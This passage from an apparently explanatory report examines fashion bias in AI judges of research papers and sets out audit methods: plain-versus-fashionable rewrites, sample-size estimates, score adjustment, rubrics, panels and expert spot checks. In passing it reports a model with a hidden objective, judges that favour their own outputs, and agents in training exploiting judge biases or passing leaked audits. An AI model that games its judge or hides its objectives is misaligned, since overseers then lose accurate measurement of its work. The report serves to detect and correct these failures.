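Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the change in taste. The table shows how much a score rose, in standard deviations, when an abstract went from the median to the 90th percentile on each feature:

| Feature of the abstract | People, 2018–2020 | People, 2023–2025 | Fixed rater, 2018–2020 | Fixed rater, 2023–2025 |
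|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long general words | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| Jargon | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Varied sentence length | 0.045 | 0.052 | −0.020 | −0.001 |

Human reviewers' reward for long general words fell by 0.073, while the fixed AI rater's fell by about 0.014. The difference, about −0.06, is the change in human taste. Human reviewers have almost stopped rewarding long words and jargon. They still give slightly higher scores to abstracts with varied sentences, which the AI rater never did.

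The subtraction relies on the assumption that a change in the papers affects people and the AI rater about equally. Zheng tested this indirectly by running the same analysis on 40 lists of random words. If something unrelated to complexity had weakened every link between wording and human scores, the random words should have shown a similar drop, but they didn't. Zheng also withdrew seven other findings that failed further checks, including some based on lists of "hype" words that turned out to be mostly ordinary words.

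It is less certain that AI writing caused the change. Human reviewers' reward for long words was already close to zero in 2020, partly recovered by 2022 and has been near zero since 2023. Complex wording in abstracts jumped only in 2024, after the reward had fallen. The study also covers only one conference and one AI rater, and it measures wording in the abstract, although the reviewers had the whole paper.

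An AI judge trained on review scores from 2018 to 2020 would have learned to reward a feature that reviewers now ignore. A standard test of agreement with human scores might not reveal this. The fixed rater's scores had a correlation of 0.245 with human scores, which Zheng notes is close to the agreement between human reviewers, even though the rater and the reviewers rewarded different features of the text.

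### Growing and shrinking topics

Human reviewers may no longer reward long words, but papers on popular topics still do well. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR submissions by topic in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*. They compared ten emerging topics, such as AI agents, AI judges and giving models more computing time to answer, with ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly, such as graph neural networks and transfer learning.

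| | Emerging topics | Declining topics |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, 2025 | 40.5% | 27.5% |
| Accepted, 2026 | 32.5% | 24.6% |
| Typical review score, 2025 | 5.46 | 4.97 |
| Typical review score, 2026 | 4.29 | 4.22 |

In 2026 the two groups had nearly the same typical score, but their acceptance rates were almost eight percentage points apart. Much of that year's gap may therefore have arisen when area chairs turned scores into decisions. If so, an AI judge trained on the decisions would learn a stronger preference for new topics than one trained on the scores.

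Xu and colleagues do not call this bias. New topics may attract better papers, and area chairs read the reviews as well as the scores. The study's choice of topics could also exaggerate the gap. A topic counted as emerging only if it had at least 50 papers in 2026, and authors may have moved into some topics because so many papers on them were accepted the year before. Promotional language in titles had no connection with a topic's acceptance rate.

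More generally, papers with the same score are accepted at different rates depending on their topic. Among papers that scored about 5.0, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% for the five most successful topics and 6.6% for the five least successful. Those are the extremes, and in 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was about six percentage points. Anyone who uses human scores as gold labels across topics will carry these differences into the test.

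### Conferences look for signals that are harder to fake

Some conferences have begun to change what they ask authors for. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where AI can now prove important results. The organisers of its 2027 meeting write in *Explaining the New Policies* that authors can now solve open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. Good results are therefore no longer strong evidence that an author understands them.

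The main response is a video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Production quality doesn't count, and reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

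Other rules limit each author to five submissions, make every submission public and put the authors' names on it. Even with the limit, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

These rules replace some old biases with others. A talk is harder to fake than an abstract, but it favours confident speakers. Naming authors makes them answerable for their work and also lets reviewers favour famous ones. ICLR now allows 20 papers per author, but only one from authors who have never published at a major AI conference. This reduces submissions, but it relies on a publication record that newcomers with unusual ideas won't have.

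FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, now lets authors use AI to write text if they disclose it, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026). The conference had banned this the year before. The new policy could put honest authors at a disadvantage, because AI reviewers in an experiment by Leysen and colleagues gave papers lower marks when the authors disclosed heavy use of AI.

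None of this transfers easily to automated alignment research. A video works because a person who doesn't understand a proof will struggle to explain it for half an hour, but a language model can fluently explain almost anything, including a mistake.

### Sparse autoencoders

Alignment research has had changes of fashion too, and sparse autoencoders are a good example. A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a city or a deceptive intention.

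In 2023, Anthropic and a separate group of researchers showed that sparse autoencoders could find recognisable features in small language models. In May 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. It also briefly gave the public access to a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, because the company had turned up the feature for it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained large sparse autoencoders that summer, and many smaller groups took up the method.

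In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A simple linear probe did better than classifiers built on the autoencoders' features, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team kept them as one tool among others, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

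Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that this was the wrong test. Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for can label examples and train a probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. An exercise that Anthropic had published in March gave this some support. Teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped them find it.

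Researchers still use the method, but it has a smaller role. Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, partly to study whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Google DeepMind published a new collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models that December.

An AI judge trained on the alignment literature of 2024 would very likely have preferred a proposal to detect harmful prompts with a sparse autoencoder over one that used a linear probe. The probe was an old and rather dull technique. The autoencoder was in the year's most talked-about papers, came with striking demonstrations and was supposed to explain the model as well as classify the prompt. Many experts would have made the same choice, so a benchmark with gold labels from 2024 would have marked it correct.

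Preferring sparse autoencoders wasn't unreasonable when they were new, because nobody knew how well they would work and finding out was worth a good deal of effort. The worse mistake would have been to approve the twentieth autoencoder proposal as readily as the first, without asking for a comparison with a linear probe. An automated judge trained on the literature of late 2025 might make the opposite mistake and mark down a proposal to search for unknown concepts because it had learned that sparse autoencoders were out of favour. This is a guess, since nobody has trained such a judge.

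## How to test an evaluator for fashion bias and correct it

Developers can test whether a judge follows fashion by giving it the same study in a plain version and a fashionable one, then comparing the scores. Researchers have built most of the parts of such an audit, but nobody appears to have published one for alignment research. The closest is an experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, who rewrote 504 machine-learning papers to vary their confidence or their English.

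### An audit in six steps

A full audit would combine their method with several others:

1. Collect alignment papers of known soundness, such as papers whose main result another team has reproduced.
2. Have a language model rewrite each paper several times, changing only the topic framing, only the jargon or only the polish.
3. Make further versions that contain a real flaw, such as test data that overlaps with the training data.
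4. Ask experts to compare the versions and throw out any rewrite that changed the substance by accident.
5. Have the judge score each version in a separate conversation.
6. Calculate how much each change moved the score.

A judge that compares papers in pairs would probably detect that two versions came from one study. Developers could instead have it compare each version, plain and fashionable, with the same unrelated paper, running each comparison in both orders.

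Topic framing is the hardest feature to change honestly. An author could accurately introduce the invented study of stray file changes as research on either software reliability or the oversight of AI agents. But calling the file changes "reward hacking" might be inaccurate, and the experts should reject that version if it is.

The experts' check matters because automated checks can miss small changes. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked their rewrites with several automated measures, and the rewrites scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals. But a rewritten paper with one wrong number could also score that high. Depending on the kind of rewrite, 57% to 80% of the matched sentences were identical to the originals, so experts could concentrate on the rest.

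*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that automates much of this work. It makes harmless changes to a text, such as a paraphrase or extra spacing, and changes that should reverse the judge's verdict. A person can accept, edit or reject each one. When a model had to edit 16 logs of AI agents to show the agent breaking a rule, people had to correct 14 of them. The four judges tested were often more sensitive to spacing and indentation than to paraphrasing, though most tests used only ten texts.

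If an audit finds no bias, developers should check that it could have detected bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this in their experiment by telling reviewers to give weight to style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then preferred the richer English 4.3 times as often as the simpler version.

### Comparing fashion with soundness

A fashion bias of 0.4 points means little until developers know how many points the judge deducts for a serious flaw. Suppose a judge gives these average scores out of ten to four versions of the same papers:

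| | Plain | Fashionable |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Flawed | 5.2 | 5.9 |

Fashion adds 0.4 points to the sound papers and 0.7 to the flawed ones, an average of 0.55. The flaw costs 0.8 points in the plain papers and 0.5 in the fashionable ones, an average of 0.65. Dividing the two averages gives

fashion effect ÷ soundness effect = 0.55 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.85

A judge with no fashion bias would score zero on this measure. This judge responds to fashion almost as strongly as to a real flaw, and a fashionable flawed paper scores within 0.1 points of a plain sound one. The flaw also lowers the score less in fashionable papers, so the style may be distracting the judge from it. An audit without flawed versions would miss this smaller penalty.

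Developers should choose a pass mark before they see the results. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes a framework in which a judge passes if the correlation between its scores and text length is below 0.2 on texts of controlled quality. For research, a limit on the ratio of the fashion effect to the soundness effect would be more informative, because a judge that ignores both fashion and flaws would also fail. If the soundness effect is close to zero, the ratio becomes huge or meaningless, but the judge is unfit for use anyway.

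### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites a text often changes more than it should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. A reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model penalized opening vowels.

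Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. The film review began with a vowel again but still had no typos, and it scored −5.6, so the vowel had made no difference. For a plain paper, the calculation is

fashion effect = score after adding fashion − score after adding and then removing it

The unwanted changes cancel out if the model makes them equally in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature under test. Macharla Vasu and colleagues got a similar benefit by comparing two rewrites from the same model, one confident and one cautious.

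This works less well for polish. If a model polishes everything it rewrites, the version it was supposed to make plain again will still be rather polished, and the audit will underestimate the bias. People may have to write some of the plain versions.

### How many papers an audit needs

If a judge ignores fashion, the fashionable version should get the higher score in about half of the pairs that aren't tied. Suppose the true figure is 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting this shift, known as 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the audit needs

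n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 ÷ 0.05)² = 784 independent pairs

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 sets the power, 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single win or loss, and 0.05 is the shift. A shift of ten points needs only 196 pairs. With 92 pairs, the size of TASTE, the smallest shift an audit could reliably detect is

2.8 × 0.5 ÷ √92 ≈ 0.146

or about 15 points. Testing topic framing, jargon and polish separately creates three chances of a false alarm. Keeping the overall risk at 5% raises the requirement to about 1,050 pairs for each feature.

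Ties increase the number of papers the test needs. GPT-5.5 gave the confident and cautious versions the same score for 72% of the papers, which left about 140 informative pairs out of 504. At that rate, getting 784 informative pairs would take 2,800 papers.

Average scores can be more efficient, depending on how consistent the judge is. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each reviewer score the same papers ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If this noise were the only source of variation, detecting an average effect of *d* points would take

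n = (2.8 × √2 × standard deviation ÷ d)²

papers. For an effect of 0.1 points, that is about 360 papers with GPT-5.5 and 2,400 with Gemini. Averaging four reviews of each version would cut Gemini's requirement to about 600. The real numbers would be higher, because fashion won't affect every paper equally. Finding even 360 alignment papers with reproduced results would be hard, so a first audit would probably detect only large biases.

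Developers can't fill the gap by collecting more votes on the same papers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges vote on pairs of chatbot answers, then repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs. For one kind of question, counting all 1,000 votes as independent produced a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once. Five rewrites of one paper aren't independent tests either, because a judge's reactions to them will be related.

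### Rewriting submissions into a common style

Once an audit has found a bias, the most direct correction is to remove differences in style before the judge reads the submissions. A model rewrites each one to the same template, in the same tone and without catchy names.

Rewriting makes papers more alike. When Baumann and colleagues had GPT models rewrite 60 papers to please AI reviewers, the average similarity between the papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529. The increase was modest, but the instructions didn't ask for a common style. The rewrites also raised scores more with GPT reviewers than with a Claude reviewer, so the model that rewrites papers into a common style should come from a different family than the judge.

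The rewrite could delete substance. A model told to remove hedging could turn "may fail on more capable models" into a firm statement or drop it. It could also replace an exact technical term with a vague everyday one, or remove a contradiction that would have exposed an error.

Developers can test for this by running the flawed papers from the audit through the rewriting model and having an expert check whether each flaw is still visible. If the model hides 15 of 100 flaws, the judge can't catch those 15, and developers can weigh that loss against the reduction in fashion bias. Rewriting papers in a common style also doesn't remove bias toward fashionable topics, and hiding the topic would make most research impossible to assess.

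### Adjusting the score

Developers can also leave the text alone and correct the score. AlpacaEval, a ranking of chatbots, used an AI judge that favoured long answers. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts, its second version introduced length-controlled win rates to reduce this effect. The method estimates how length affects the judge's preferences, then calculates how often each chatbot would win if the answers were equally long. A similar correction for fashion would be

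adjusted score = score − b × fashionability

where *b* is again the strength of the bias, in points per unit of fashionability.

The value of *b* has to come from an experiment. Suppose papers on reward hacking score 0.5 points higher than other papers, and they deserve 0.3 points of that gap because the problem is more important. Subtracting the whole 0.5 would leave their scores 0.3 points too low. An audit of topic framing could help estimate the undeserved 0.2, but people would still have to decide how much the topic itself matters.

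Removing one bias can also create another. Reber and colleagues examined a reward model whose developers had tried to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for longer answers. Double rewriting suggested that the length bias had shrunk less than a simple comparison implied, and that the new model might penalise complex answers. Such a penalty could lower the score of a careful alignment paper that needs many conditions to state its result correctly.

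### Specific rubrics

A rubric can direct the judge's attention to the substance. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), AI judges without that direction scored a pitch for a tutoring company in China above 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. None noticed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021.

Song and colleagues then had each judge write down background knowledge on the subject, list its likely biases and create its own rubric before scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 9.9.

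This procedure reduced the correlation between the judges' scores by 21% to 34% on texts by two models. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from shared surface cues. The evidence is suggestive, but judges with different rubrics are partly scoring different things, so they would agree less even if every rubric were good. Agreement rose on academic and educational writing, where professional standards are clearer. Song and colleagues had no human scores, so they couldn't tell which method was more accurate.

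A second RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), did compare rubrics with expert grades. It tested five ways of using AI graders on student essays, biology answers, logs of agents ordering DNA and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method gave the grader the experts' rubric in a single prompt. Others had a model add detail to the rubric, split it into weighted criteria or tune the prompt automatically.

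The single rubric usually did best. These are GPT-4.1's average errors, as a share of the scale:

| Method | Harmful requests | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Split into weighted criteria | 23.5% | 13.6% |
| Elaborated by a model | 43.6% | 13.1% |
| Automatically tuned prompt | 46.9% | 20.2% |

Checking one item at a time seemed to help some smaller models grade the biology answers, which experts had graded against lists of up to 22 specific points. The models in this study are old, and none of the tasks involved grading a research paper. The results still suggest that developers should have experts write a specific rubric and be wary of letting a model expand it. The results don't rule out a fashion bias that the grader shares with the experts.

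### Self-preference under clear criteria

A specific rubric doesn't stop a judge from favouring its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained commas or whether code passed a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

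self-preference = rate of wrongly passing its own answers ÷ rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is less serious than it sounds, because it made few mistakes of any kind (97% of its verdicts were accurate). GPT-5's errors were also hard to judge, which explains part of the ratio, but among answers of similar difficulty it was still mostly between 7 and 15. On the simpler instructions, nearly every judge's ratio was above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

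On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Pombal and colleagues measured the extra points against the majority vote of five AI judges, so they would have missed any preference that all five shared. Criteria about communication were more prone to this bias than criteria about accuracy. For alignment papers, a question such as "Did the authors test a second model?" is probably safer than "Is the argument compelling?"

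Judges showed considerably stronger self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they used a rubric. Self-preference matters for automated research because copies of one model may both write and judge the papers. An audit can test for it by having models from two families write the fashionable versions. If a judge favours those versions only when its own family wrote them, the cause is self-preference.

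### Panels of different models

Using a panel of judges from different model families reduces the effect of each judge's self-preference. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote among five families reduced self-preference on simple instructions but did not eliminate it, and the vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges.

Panels are much less useful against errors that their members share. Hossain and colleagues calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

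effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges based on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, answering 91% to 93% of a general test correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

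On a dataset about safety, the same three judges were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Adding three Gemini judges and five small open ones raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71%. But on the general test, the larger panel did slightly worse than the three strong judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%), so developers can't assume that the most varied panel will be the most accurate.

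Averaging judges' scores does not remove any of the fashion bias they share. If three judges add 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 points to fashionable papers, their average adds 0.4. Averaging also makes the scores less noisy, so the bias will affect the outcome of close cases more consistently than it would with a single judge.

Averaging scores can also make judges seem to agree more than they do on individual texts. When Song and colleagues averaged scores over 100 writing tasks, their three judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation on individual texts was only 0.72. A panel whose judges agree when ranking AI systems may still be a poor source of rewards for single papers.

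How closely AI judges agree with people also depends on what they are judging. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares AI judges with people on the same answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, agreement between AI judges and people was 88% of the agreement among people. On two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66%. A panel may therefore be reasonable for checking whether a paper followed its stated method, but weaker for deciding which research direction deserves funding.

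### Random checks by experts

Experts can't read everything, but they can grade a random sample of the papers the judge has scored. The sample has to include papers the judge rejected. If experts see only the highest-scoring papers, they may find some weak, fashionable ones but will miss the sound papers that scored low.

A small sample can reveal a common problem. Suppose 2% of the papers that a judge approves are polished but unsound. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one is

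1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If experts recognise only one in ten of these papers, the chance that they catch at least one falls to 18%. Random checks therefore work well only for finding errors that experts notice when they look.

Expert grades can also guide the other corrections. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight sets of factual questions to choose between a simple majority vote and more complicated rules. They chose the majority vote every time, which suggests that more complicated rules often aren't worth the trouble.

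Experts follow fashions too, so developers should test them. They could randomly give each expert either the plain or the fashionable version of a paper. If the experts' scores differ between versions by as much as the judge's do, those scores can't serve as the standard for correcting the judge.

### Why one audit isn't enough

An audit measures how a judge responds to papers that already exist. Once authors or agents try to raise their scores, they produce different papers, and selecting the highest-scoring papers magnifies even a small bias.

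Agents in training can also find cues that the audit didn't include. If developers correct a judge's preference for jargon, an agent can still gain from anything else that impresses the judge, such as a long list of references. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab describes a test of AI judges called CALM that covers twelve biases, including trust in answers with fake citations. Even if developers corrected for all twelve, an agent could still find and exploit a bias that the test doesn't cover.

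A preliminary experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that a judge can quickly stop being useful once a model is optimised against it. They trained one reward model on ordinary AI preferences and another on preferences from judges that had first written down their knowledge. When they optimised a small language model against the first, true quality peaked at step 400 and then fell. Against the second, it held up until step 1,200. The second reward model delayed the decline, but an audit at the start of training would have missed it in both cases.

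Developers should therefore repeat the audit during training, using papers that the agents have recently written. They should keep the test papers and the rewriting instructions secret, since an agent or judge trained on them could pass the audit without improving elsewhere. Between audits, they should watch for a judge's average score that keeps rising while experts' grades on random samples stay flat.

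A new model version or rubric for the judge calls for another audit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy separately from its sensitivity to order and length, and a new version could be more accurate but also more sensitive to length. Rubrics change because people revise their criteria as they read more outputs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes publishing a short "Judge Card" that reports how a judge's verdicts change in response to things that shouldn't affect them. If the card also listed the model version, the rubric and the date, readers could tell whether the audit still applied.

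The fashionable versions also go out of date. An audit written in 2024 might have used sparse autoencoders to make papers look fashionable, and a judge that passed it could still be biased towards whatever is popular in 2027.
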